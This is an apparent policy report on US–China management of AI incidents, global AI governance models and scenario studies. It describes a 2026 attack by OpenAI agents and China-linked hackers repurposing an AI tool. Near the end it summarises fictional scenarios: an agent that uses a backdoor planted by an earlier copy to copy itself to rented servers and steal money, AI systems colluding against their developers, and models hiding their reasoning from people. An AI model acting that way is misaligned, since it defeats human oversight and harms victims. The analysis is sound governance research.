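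Washington and Beijing also described the danger differently. Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos* reports that Bessent claimed in November that any AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July appears to contradict this. Chinese coverage of that attack was fairly restrained. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) describes one report on how defenders could spot risky behaviour among cooperating agents and another praising GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai that Hugging Face had used in its investigation. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* says the model also helped contain the incident, but according to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's own security team had contained it beforehand.

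These reports at least treated the attack as an engineering problem rather than as American aggression. That was easier because OpenAI had accepted responsibility, the main victim was a company based in New York, and Hugging Face could say what had happened. It would be harder if an American AI agent got into a Chinese ministry's systems.

The diplomatic response was faster than after Chernobyl but had much less substance. The United States and China announced their channel less than three months after the July attack, whereas the nuclear conventions took five months. But the conventions had published texts that specified what governments must report. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, four months after the attack, their governments had not published a definition of an AI incident.

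The competition continued as before. Washington tightened its chip controls in November and still argued that slowing down would help China catch up. As after WannaCry, the organisations closest to the trouble changed their practices, but relations between states changed little. Wilkinson and colleagues could reasonably reply that nothing in 2026 was bad enough to count as the crisis they have in mind. If so, their main claim about AI remains untested, and smaller accidents may not be enough to bring about the agreement.

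### When only one side is hurt

In a more hostile incident, hackers with suspected links to China used an AI tool called Artex to break into several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The New York Times reported the breaches on 4 December, citing American officials. The Chinese embassy denied involvement and called for new international rules, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

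The harm fell on one country, and it is unclear who was responsible. A Chinese engineer had released Artex in the summer to help organisations defend themselves, and hackers adapted it for attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. The engineer may have had nothing to do with the hackers, who may or may not have worked for the Chinese state. It was also unclear how serious the breaches were.

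A senior Democrat in Congress called the news "a call to action" and wanted the government to rebuild its depleted cybersecurity agency, CISA. Trump responded, "It's life. We spy on China, they spy on us." His indifference kept a damaging story from becoming a diplomatic crisis, at least in the first days, but it also removed any pressure to use the story to reach an agreement. Governments have long treated spying as normal, if unfriendly, so an AI incident that looks like spying may lead to neither cooperation nor escalation.

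If the attack had shut down hospitals instead of exposing files, American leaders would have come under pressure to retaliate while the evidence of who was responsible was still incomplete.

### Preparing for the next incident

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments keep draft treaties ready. Negotiators would settle the scope, main duties and wording when nothing urgent was happening, and leave approval for later. The draft should have separate parts, so that a banking crisis and a biological threat don't require the same text, and existing bodies should enforce it.

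The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration, supports the case for drafting agreements early. American officials had a draft years before enough governments were willing to adopt it. No sudden disaster brought about the amendment, but in 2013 President Obama and President Xi agreed to work together on these gases, and manufacturers were developing substitutes. Governments with a ready draft may therefore be able to act when interests change for ordinary reasons, without waiting for people to get hurt.

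A useful draft agreement on AI incidents could be short. It might require each side to preserve its logs, answer technical questions within a day and suspend a runaway system on request while both investigate. Washington and Beijing would still have to agree on which incidents it covers, and they are more likely to do so in a routine meeting than during an emergency in which patients' records are locked.

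A second proposal is to give national AI safety and security institutes a formal role in emergencies. At present, most of them study models and advise. A government could define a trigger in advance, such as an agent copying itself to computers its developer doesn't control. If that happened, the institute could demand data quickly and other authorities could restrict the system for a limited time. Chatham House wants courts and transparency rules to limit these powers, because an official with a vague emergency mandate could use it against an unpopular company.

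The United States would first have to give CAISI more money and new powers over developers. Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest international rapid-response teams, starting with allies because they already trust one another with secrets. Those teams would help Britain and the United States deal with the same outbreak, but China would not want them in its data centres and might see them as one more American alliance. For a US–China incident, both governments would need to have agreed on at least a few named engineers whom they would let in or whose findings they would believe.

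Joint exercises are an inexpensive way to find out who those engineers should be. Officials work through an invented crisis and can discover, for instance, that the Chinese team needs logs that nobody on the American team may release. They can also practise describing an incident publicly before they know its cause. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend joint investigations too, and cite Britain and the EU, which together blamed Russia for cyberattacks. Their example is a poor model for rivals, because Britain and the EU were partners who already distrusted Russia, while American and Chinese experts would have to agree on a finding that might embarrass one of their own governments.

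Exercises also do little if nobody acts on the results. From January to August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza pandemic starting in China. It revealed shortages of medical equipment and confusion over which agency was in charge. Both problems returned a few months later with COVID-19.

The most detailed proposal comes from Mengesha (2026), who argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers put most of their effort into preventing disasters and too little into what several organisations would do together if prevention failed. He proposes a registry of shared response plans, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would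 do and what resources they had set aside.

Comparing the plans would expose conflicts early. Suppose a developer plans to ask a cloud company to close any accounts that escaped agents are using, but the cloud company's plan is to close customers' accounts only after a court order. In that case, the agents could keep running all weekend. The registry's staff could spot the mismatch months beforehand, and the two companies could fix it with a contract.

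The plans might also make organisations more willing to cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players avoid a shared loss only if their combined contributions reach a threshold. When the players don't know the threshold, they contribute too little, even though they would all be better off cooperating. He attributes this to each player's doubt that the others will do enough. A company that has seen its competitors' plans and knows they have committed money to them has less reason for such doubt.

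Companies have reasons to resist precise plans, as Mengesha acknowledges. Such plans cost money and may set off false alarms, while vague ones let managers decide later and keep their bargaining power with regulators. He suggests rewarding good plans with government contracts or access to public computing power, and possibly requiring companies to post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. The scenarios might be public, but the plans would need protection, because an attacker could learn from them how to avoid a response.

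A published plan can also encourage a race. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals allow a developer to lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a dangerous capability level without similar safeguards. This if-then rule is clear, but every competitor can see from it that one careless company can free the others to relax their precautions. Two governments that exchanged such plans would each learn exactly when the other intended to speed up.

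The United States and China have no common authority that could run such a registry or collect the bonds. They could still exchange a few plans through their dialogue, starting with how each would stop an escaped agent and which office would do it. If an American system then broke into a Chinese network, Beijing could check whether the developer and Washington were following the plan. Following it would not prove that the incident was an accident, but if they didn't follow it, Beijing would have a specific question to ask before responding.

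## Why global AI governance stalls or splits

The United States and China have no common authority over AI, although international organisations have written many rules for it. A UN scientific panel found more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines by July 2026 and judged them fragmented and inconsistent, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). It added that hardly anyone tests whether they work. Some political scientists see such a patchwork as a sign that cooperation has broken down, while others see it as the normal way to govern a complicated subject. The two views lead to different expectations about how the great powers would handle an AI crisis.

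### Four causes of gridlock

In a 2013 book, Thomas Hale, David Held and Kevin Young used the term "gridlock" for multilateral cooperation stalling as the need for it grows. Held's summary for openDemocracy, *Gridlock*, traces the problem largely to earlier success. After 1945, international institutions helped keep the peace between the great powers and open up trade. Countries grew richer and depended more on one another, which created new problems. Governments founded more institutions to deal with them, but the problems eventually outgrew the institutions. The number of intergovernmental organisations, counting their offshoots, rose from 37 in 1909 to 7,608 in 2011.

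One cause of gridlock is that more countries have a say. The United States could more or less write the rules of the postwar economy with some advice from Britain and other allies, but after the 2008 financial crisis the established powers needed the whole G20. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country whose consent is needed has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to a treaty, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is 73 per cent with three countries and only 12 per cent with twenty.

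The small number of parties involved should make frontier AI fairly easy to govern. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) points out that so few powers can build or regulate advanced AI that a deal between the United States, China and the EU might be enough to limit the main risks. But having few parties doesn't help if they are unwilling to agree. If the EU is 90 per cent likely to agree and the other two are only 30 per cent likely each, and they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is about 8 per cent. Twenty countries that were each 90 per cent likely to agree would have a 12 per cent chance.

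Institutional inertia is another cause. The founders of the postwar institutions gave the strongest countries special privileges to make sure they joined, and seldom planned for changes in power. The United States and China can each veto UN Security Council decisions, so the Council cannot order either of them to stop a training run. Inertia also affects older agencies that have taken up AI, such as the International Labour Organization and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, observe that many of these bodies were not designed for AI, have patchy membership and have few means of enforcement.

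International problems have become harder to solve because agreements now reach deep into domestic affairs. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to negotiate a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 also covered subjects such as intellectual property, and its 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. AI affects nearly every domestic policy, and governments can endorse the same principle but interpret it differently. As Roberts and colleagues note, all G20 members support "fairness" in AI, yet the EU heavily restricts facial recognition while China, citing social stability, permits systems that recognise ethnicity.

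The remaining cause is fragmentation. When many institutions cover one subject, their mandates conflict and they compete for money and attention. The ITU and three other bodies all write technical standards for AI, so companies can choose whichever standard suits them best, which is called forum shopping. Countries can also stay in separate groups. For example, China never joined the Global Partnership on AI, which 15 countries founded in 2020.

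Most of these causes are institutional, and Roberts and colleagues call them second-order problems. They argue that AI also suffers from a first-order problem, the lack of any authority above states that can enforce their promises or reveal their intentions. Governments that expect AI to bring military and economic advantage are especially reluctant to trust one another. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American export controls were damaging the prospects for cooperation. For frontier AI, the first-order problem looks larger, since the United States and China could settle a great deal between themselves without any institution if they wanted to.

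### Ways out

Hale and Held's *Breaking the Cycle of Gridlock* explains how gridlock can reinforce itself. When governments fail to manage a problem such as a financial crisis, the people it hurts may turn to nationalist politicians, who then weaken international institutions further. Hale, Held and eleven other analysts also looked for exceptions, which they published in 2017 as *Beyond Gridlock*. They concluded that gridlock is widespread but "not omnipresent or determinative", as the Blavatnik School of Government's *Beyond gridlock in world politics* puts it. The table lists the seven ways out they found, with a rough judgement of how well each suits frontier AI.

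| Way out | Example | Prospects for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Major powers come to want a solution | Nuclear talks with Iran | Good for narrow deals, which leaders can reverse |
| An established institution makes new rules without waiting for its members | Trade disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO) | Poor, since no AI body has such powers |
| Experts settle technical questions that attract little political attention | Internet domain names | Fair for test methods and the format of warnings |
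| Many organisations work towards one goal | Climate action by cities and companies | Good for reporting incidents, poor for limits on development |
| International commitments strengthen domestic groups that want to comply | Human rights | Fair in Europe and some US states |
| Activists join forces with reform-minded governments | The treaty banning landmines | Poor while the leading powers stay out |
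| Officials frustrated by deadlock try a new approach | The climate diplomats behind the Paris Agreement | Hard to predict |

The agreement on a US–China incident channel fits the top row best. Hale and Held expect major powers to act when at least one has a strong interest in solving a problem and no other is opposed. They also warn that the results tend to be "too narrow, ad hoc, and reversible" to last. The 2015 Iran agreement supports their warning, because the United States left it three years later.

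Hale and Held were too hopeful about the WTO. They praised its judges for resolving disputes that its members had not written rules for, and thought that deadlock elsewhere might have made the judges more independent. In December 2019 the WTO's appeal body stopped working because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. An AI agency with similar independence would be just as vulnerable to a large member that disliked its rulings.

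They see the most potential in cooperation among many organisations with a shared goal, provided that each contribution helps on its own and success doesn't depend on everyone keeping their promise. If ten countries each promise to cut emissions by ten tonnes and one drops out, the other nine still save 90 tonnes. But if ten laboratories each promise to lock up a dangerous virus and one lets it escape, the other nine's care achieves very little.

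Every honest incident report helps whoever receives it, even if other developers report nothing. Limits on the most dangerous systems depend on every developer complying, because a single careless one may be enough to cause a disaster. A loose network of organisations is therefore better suited to spreading warnings than to restricting development.

### Regime complexes

A regime complex is a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body in charge. It lies between a single comprehensive system and a collection of unconnected institutions. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Victor and Keohane (2010) use the term for the many narrow agreements on climate, which they describe as loosely coupled. They doubt that governments could replace these agreements with one comprehensive system.

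Loose coupling lets governments change one agreement without reopening the rest, but it does not guarantee good results. Keohane and Victor would judge a regime complex by its coherence, effectiveness, determinacy, sustainability, accountability and epistemic quality. Determinacy means the rules are clear enough for people to know what to do, and epistemic quality means they rest on sound knowledge. AI governance has improved in epistemic quality since the UN set up its scientific panel. It does badly on determinacy, because Washington and Beijing have not even published a definition of an incident.

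Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives three reasons to expect AI to be governed by many separate bodies rather than one. Governments can divide up tasks that no single body could handle, choose different members for different subjects, and start with voluntary rules where a treaty would take too long. The paper also warns that, without a central authority, these bodies may leave gaps, duplicate each other's work or contradict one another. It adds that dissatisfied powers may turn to a friendlier forum or set up rival bodies that undermine the existing ones, which is especially common between adversaries such as the United States and China.

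Roberts and colleagues call the present arrangement for AI a weak regime complex, in which most bodies work alone. Some build on each other's work, as the G7 did when it drew on the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich democracies, for its 2023 code of conduct. Working alone does little harm when bodies have different jobs, such as restricting autonomous weapons and advising businesses on risk, but it produces contradictions when several of them write general principles for AI.

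To strengthen the regime complex, Roberts and colleagues propose that an expert body suggest common goals and that institutions share information and agree on who does what. They suggest the OECD as a stopgap for the expert body, with the G20 commissioning its work to include China. Their precedent is climate policy after the failed 2009 Copenhagen summit, when governments stopped relying on one central bargain and also encouraged cities and companies to act. They accept that rivalry makes AI harder to govern. By Hale and Held's condition, the climate precedent also suits incident reports better than limits on development.

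### One central body or many

The main alternative is a central agency. In 2023 OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international agency for superintelligence modelled on the IAEA, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. Cihon and colleagues had examined the trade-offs of centralisation in 2020, using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements.

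A central body has more authority than a set of separate agreements. Countries take WTO rules so seriously that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking them. Environmental agreements have no central body, and they have worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to substitutes that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments did not correct this until the Kigali Amendment. Something similar could happen with AI if one body urged developers to publish their model weights for poorer countries to use while another urged them to keep the weights secret.

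Central bodies are slow to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. Cihon and colleagues expect particular trouble with new technologies when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments, and both are true of AI. A powerful body also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators gave up most of the Paris Agreement's binding obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later withdrew.

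Forum shopping can do harm when a company looks for the mildest standard, because this weakens the other standards. A well-designed central body could prevent that. But according to *Fragmentation and the Future*, the journal version of the study, scattered institutions may organise themselves without anyone in charge, and forum shopping can be beneficial because a government that finds one forum blocked can try another. In the 2000s, for instance, an American-led partnership in Asia and the Pacific obtained voluntary climate commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

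The evidence on capture, in which an industry or a powerful state gains control of its regulator, is also mixed. A single regulator is easier to lobby than many. But when governance is spread across many bodies, only rich companies and countries can send people to every meeting, so they may dominate that system too. Roberts and colleagues think an AI agency would be more vulnerable to capture than the IAEA because AI companies have so much money at stake.

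Dispersed institutions should be more resilient because they are unlikely to all fail at once, but how much this helps depends on the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one central body would work in 70 per cent of emergencies and each of three separate bodies in 60 per cent. If any of the three can publish advice on blocking runaway agents, at least one would do so 94 per cent of the time. But a warning that must pass through all three would arrive only 22 per cent of the time. Dispersal therefore helps when any one body can do the task alone, but makes failure more likely when several must act in turn, as when a developer warns its own government, which then warns a foreign one.

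Roberts and colleagues reject an IAEA for AI mainly because AI covers too many subjects and, unlike nuclear technology, depends on no scarce material. Both objections are weaker for frontier AI. The most advanced chips are scarce, and a central body could confine itself to the largest computing facilities, as Cihon and colleagues suggest. The need for political agreement is a harder obstacle to overcome. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, but it gained substantial powers only after they concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, by which time they broadly agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons.

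### What exists in late 2026

No international body can inspect an AI laboratory or give it orders. The table lists the main bodies, with the G20 for comparison.

| Body | Members | What it can do | Both the US and China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving as individuals | Assess the evidence | No government has a seat |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Hold discussions | Yes |
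| AI summits | Countries the host invites | Issue voluntary declarations | Sometimes |
| Network of AI institutes | Ten founders, including the US, the EU, Britain and Japan | Run joint tests and compare methods | US only |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed by China as open to all | Promote cooperation and help poorer countries | China only |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU taking part | Agree on voluntary codes | US only |
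| OECD | 38 mostly rich democracies | Publish principles, data and comparisons | US only |
| G20 | Large economies, rich and poor | Endorse principles | Yes |

The two UN bodies, both created by the General Assembly, are the newest. The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates through an open call and an independent review, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). When the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against.

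In its preliminary report, published on 1 July, the panel described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may find that it is too late once the evidence is clear (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The panel has a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate", but McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, objects that deciding what counts as a risk is already political. He also thinks the UN's wish to spread AI quickly will make poorer countries more dependent on the companies that dominate it.

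The Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying that it gave every country "a seat at the table" for the first time. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries took part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. But the new participants have their own priorities. In the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A forum in which every government has an equal say will probably spend more time on access to AI than on AI agents that escape human control.

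The AI summits have a mixed record of bringing the United States and China together. Both countries signed the declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. In Paris in February 2025, China signed and the United States refused. A year later, both were among the more than 80 countries that endorsed the declaration in New Delhi. These declarations are easy to sign because they require little of the countries that sign them.

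The AI safety institutes have more technical skill. Their network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, brings together people who test models, but China is not a member. In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, so the organization would be unlikely to bring the United States and China together even if both could join.

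*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that states still set the agenda, negotiate the commitments and decide how to carry them out. Companies and activists also take part in many AI governance bodies, but their role is limited. A developer may address a UN meeting on AI incidents, for example, but it cannot commit its government to report them.

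### What each model predicts

The theories lead to different expectations about warnings and rivalry. Another possibility is that rival blocs form, with each leading power building its own alliances, standards and institutions. Fragmented coexistence is the thesis that incompatible systems will last side by side without merging or openly breaking with each other, and that governments will settle for a few rules to avoid interfering with one another.

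| Model | Crisis management | Competitive escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Gridlock | Thin bilateral deals when the interests of major powers coincide | No institution can restrain it |
| Regime complex | Narrow cooperation in several forums, which continues when one fails | Disputes stay mostly within the forum where they began |
| Rival blocs | Good warning among allies, poor warning between blocs | Each bloc competes for members and tightens its controls |
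| Fragmented coexistence | Basic contact that doesn't develop much further | Continues, but both sides avoid an open break |

Gridlock accounts well for the events of 2026. The two governments agreed on a channel with few published terms, while the broad UN process produced discussion. Fragmented coexistence fits about as well, since Washington tightened its chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen summit and the talks still went ahead. One year of events therefore does little to distinguish the theories. Fragmented coexistence is hard to refute because almost any outcome short of a treaty or a rupture would be consistent with it.

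If AI governance is a regime complex of loosely coupled institutions, rather than gridlocked, the AI channel should survive a breakdown in trade relations. But the US Treasury runs the channel alongside the trade talks. If the trade truce lapsed on 10 January 2027, the channel closing with it would count against the regime-complex view, while engineers on both sides continuing to talk would count in its favour. An extension of the truce would leave the question open.

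The institutes' network excludes China, and the United States would probably stay out of the Shanghai organisation, which suggests that rival blocs are forming. This could make it much harder for warnings to get through. If ten countries split into two blocs of five, 25 of the 45 possible pairs would lie across the divide. A single line between the two leaders could still carry messages, but a warning from a follower in one bloc to a follower in the other would need three handovers. If each handover works 80 per cent of the time, the warning arrives about half the time. Countries that belong to both blocs could shorten the route, so whether Washington and Beijing make their partners choose affects everyone's safety.

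### Whether fragmentation is workable

Several writers welcome fragmented governance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* expects rules to emerge where organisations use AI, such as in banks, laboratories and hospitals, and advises against waiting for global governance. This claim covers only the adoption of AI, not infrastructure such as chips and data centres. Incompatible rules for credit decisions raise companies' costs, but they are unlikely to be mistaken for an attack.

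Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) go further in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, written for the Brookings Institution. They argue that a network of institutions can react faster than a central body, and that duplicated efforts serve as experiments, some of which will succeed. They compare such a network to the internet, which reroutes data when a connection fails. But they make an exception for military AI, where they see no prospect of wider agreement on guardrails unless the United States and China agree first.

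The Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge has collected the most evidence. Its researchers analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies over a decade. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports that the bodies had arrived at similar priorities, including accountability, data protection and security cooperation, although the researchers had expected them to diverge. Turbov calls their different methods functionally equivalent. For example, APEC economies want officials to approve the use of an AI system before it starts, while the Southeast Asian association ASEAN wants people to know when a system affects them. In Turbov's view, both methods make AI decisions open to challenge, so governments can work together without adopting the same rules.

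Similar priorities on paper may not produce similar results in practice, however. A citizen told that a computer has refused her a loan may have no way to appeal, and an official who approves systems in advance may approve all of them. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Roberts and colleagues point out that by early 2023, fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO on the tools for carrying it out. Turbov also cites COVID-19 as a case in which governments learned to govern AI quickly while using it. They may have, but they were also competing for vaccines at the time.

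People who consider fragmentation dangerous also cite the internet. The Carnegie Endowment treats cyberspace as a cautionary tale in which discord among the major powers split governance, whereas Kerry and colleagues treat the internet as a partial model. The two accounts concern different tasks. Engineers and companies have kept the internet's address system running through political disputes because all countries need it and few voters know about it. Governments have had far less success agreeing on how to behave when one of them breaks into another's networks.

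An AI incident involves both kinds of task. Engineers from rival countries could agree on how to describe a runaway agent and the addresses it is using, and several bodies could spread that description. But governments would have to say whether the agent's owner meant to attack, and having more forums would not make them more willing to tell the truth.

The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, because the optimists are mostly writing about everyday uses of AI and the pessimists about crises between great powers. They still disagree about whether the existing bodies would pass a warning across a political divide. The incidents of July 2026 offer some evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic contacted the European Commission themselves, and no public account describes a warning that reached a government through the UN, the summits or the institutes' network. Defenders of fragmentation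 can fairly reply that nobody had given those bodies the job. The institutes could test how well they would do it by sending details of an invented incident to governments inside and outside their network, including China's, and recording who received the details, how long it took and whether anyone could act on the information.

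## Which conditions scenario studies find decisive

Researchers also invent larger incidents to explore how the rivalry over AI might turn out. A scenario study describes several possible futures, each as a chain of events that follows from stated assumptions. In a simulation exercise, people play ministers or company chiefs and respond to a crisis as it unfolds. Both methods can show which conditions distinguish a future with a treaty from one with a war, but not how likely those futures are.

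### How researchers build a scenario

Scenario writers usually list factors that could change the outcome and keep the few that matter most. They then combine these in different ways, drop combinations that make no sense to them or their advisers, and turn the rest into stories.

The OECD (2024) sorts futures into a table of four boxes, based on how much priority global governance gives to safety and responsibility and how much it gives to inclusion and access. Governments achieve both in the best future, one at the expense of the other in two others, and neither in the worst. The table is easy to understand, but rivalry is not one of its factors, so a world close to war and a world at peace could end up in the same box.

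*AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, combines six uncertainties into five scenarios. The scenarios include no new policies, because officials are meant to test their own against them. To judge whether an incident channel would help, an official therefore has to add one to each scenario and work out what would change.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the Brussels think tank that proposed making Europe a broker, gives the most detailed account of its method. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents its five scenarios. CFG started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions. They include whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States,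 China and the EU, have signed a binding agreement to restrict the most dangerous models.

Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations. CFG's researchers discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these using comments from 20 outside experts. They excluded people directly affiliated with industry to keep commercial interests out.

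Some of the discarded combinations are important for relations between the great powers. CFG ruled out an arms race between the United States and China unless AI can already automate AI research, because it judged that governments would not otherwise give AI such a high priority. That judgement removes 128 of the 512 combinations. CFG also set aside futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considers these futures plausible but less useful for planning, so the number of its stories that contain misuse is not evidence of how common misuse will be.

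CFG considered giving each scenario a probability and decided against it. A detailed story is usually improbable even when every step in it is likely. A story with eight steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, has only a 17 per cent chance of coming true. Shahar Avin surveyed ways of exploring the future of AI in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* and concluded that no tool can predict it reliably. He thinks such tools are still useful because they widen the range of futures people consider and give people a common language for discussing those futures.

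Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) are more ambitious in *AI 2027* and aim for predictive accuracy. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI but that their median forecasts were somewhat later. As an invented example of how these can differ, AGI might have a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029, and a smaller chance in each later year. The most likely year would be 2027, but the median would fall after 2029 because the chances up to then add up to only 45 per cent.

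### RAND's eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) wrote eight short scenarios for RAND in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They drafted the scenarios after reading existing research, then revised them after interviewing 26 specialists in AI and geopolitics. They chose scenarios with large effects over probable ones, because a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparation.

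Their futures differ in whether one actor leads the development of AGI or several race closely. They also differ in whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development stops. The table gives the main assumption behind each future.

| Future | Who develops AGI | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries | Allies withhold chips together, and defence keeps pace with attack |
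| Cold War 2 | Mainly the United States and China | AGI stays expensive, and neither can stop the other from building it |
| The Wild Frontier | Many states, companies and groups | AGI becomes cheap and easy to copy |
| The Corked Bottle | Several countries, until a treaty | A serious accident comes early, while few can build AGI |
| The New '90s | The United States | Attack is easier than defence, so Washington takes control and stays over a year ahead |
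| Authoritarian Advantage | China | AGI helps authoritarian governments more than democracies |
| The AGI Coup | A few companies | Developers lose control, and AI systems work together against them |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | The United States is ahead | Beijing expects to fall behind for good and acts first |

Development stops in two of the eight futures because RAND made "halted" one of four possible results and wrote one story for each combination of its two dimensions. The proportion therefore doesn't mean that development has a one in four chance of stopping. The stories can be used to explain what might lead to a given result, but not to find out which result a given situation leads to. Pavel and colleagues also admit that the two dimensions affect each other, since export controls, for example, can reduce the number of developers.

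When the United States is far ahead, the outcome depends heavily on how Beijing responds. In The New '90s, China trails and the United States decides who gets the benefits of AGI. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, Chinese leaders see the American lead growing and conclude that they must act before it becomes permanent, perhaps by threatening Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941 under pressure from American sanctions. They add that China, unlike Japan then, has nuclear weapons and depends heavily on world trade, both of which could restrain it. Still, an American strategist who wants a larger lead has to explain why it would produce the first future rather than the second.

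Of RAND's scenarios, The Corked Bottle comes closest to joint crisis management. After an AI system damages critical infrastructure, governments agree to restrict AGI and let monitors into their data centres. The United States and China both sign, but each quietly continues some of the forbidden work because it suspects the other of doing the same. The treaty slows development but doesn't make either side feel safe.

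RAND considered a future in which AGI strengthens both the United States and China relative to everyone else, but did not write a separate scenario for it. It assumed that such a gain would usually favour one of the two, and covered it partly in other scenarios. For Europe and the middle powers, that omission matters more than which of the two comes out slightly ahead.

### Ten endings and what divides them

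The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, each with two endings told year by year. The companies in them are fictional.

| Scenario | Ending A | Ending B | What divides the endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter: useful AI, slow progress | Decentralised mayhem: hackers use freely available agents | Whether one huge training run succeeds |
| Big AI | The agent economy: growth, with costs for workers | Silicon blackmail: companies defy governments | How much power a few firms gain |
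| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia: a treaty with inspections | Unstable pause: both sides resume the race | Whether scientists learn to detect deception by AI |
| Arms race | Hot war | Multipolar world: an uneasy truce | Whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it |
| Take-off | The cognitive revolution: abundance | Loss of control | Whether AI systems truly share human aims |

In three of the five scenarios, the ending depends on a technical question that no negotiator could settle. This is most surprising in Diplomacy, whose name suggests that diplomats decide the outcome.

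Its main turning point comes in late 2027, after the developer FrontierAI has released Nova, an agent that runs errands and writes software for millions of people. A user presses Nova to make quick money by trading cryptocurrency. Nova finds a backdoor that an earlier copy had planted in FrontierAI's systems while helping engineers with security, and copies itself to rented servers. The copies steal about $140,000 through scams before the company and the US military's Cyber Command shut them down.

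Few people lose much, but the public can easily imagine what a stronger system might do. Within weeks, the American president asks companies to pause further deployments. Participants at a summit in Washington then agree to fund joint safety research, and the US and Chinese leaders set up a hotline.

In February 2029 EthosAI, the most cautious American developer, warns that it can't make its newest model safe to release. Its filters catch 95 per cent of attempts to bypass its safeguards, but a terrorist needs to succeed only once. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting through at least once. EthosAI asks both governments to ban models above a certain level, including models that companies use only internally.

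Neither leader is willing to stop development at home. They agree over the hotline to keep more capable models from the public, protect their data centres better and ban freely available models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. The agreement works without much trust because each government can see what the other's companies release, but it does not restrict secret military work.

The scenario then splits into two paths. In "Licensed utopia", researchers learn in October 2029 to tell with high accuracy whether a model is being deceptive, and within six months they can correct it. Governments then sign a treaty in 2031 that requires companies to hold licences and undergo IAEA inspections. In "Unstable pause", newer models no longer reason in text that people can read, so researchers understand them less. The ban on releases makes this worse, because outside scientists can study only older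 models. In July 2031 a new American president allows limited use of the most advanced systems for government research. Beijing does the same within days, and the competition resumes.

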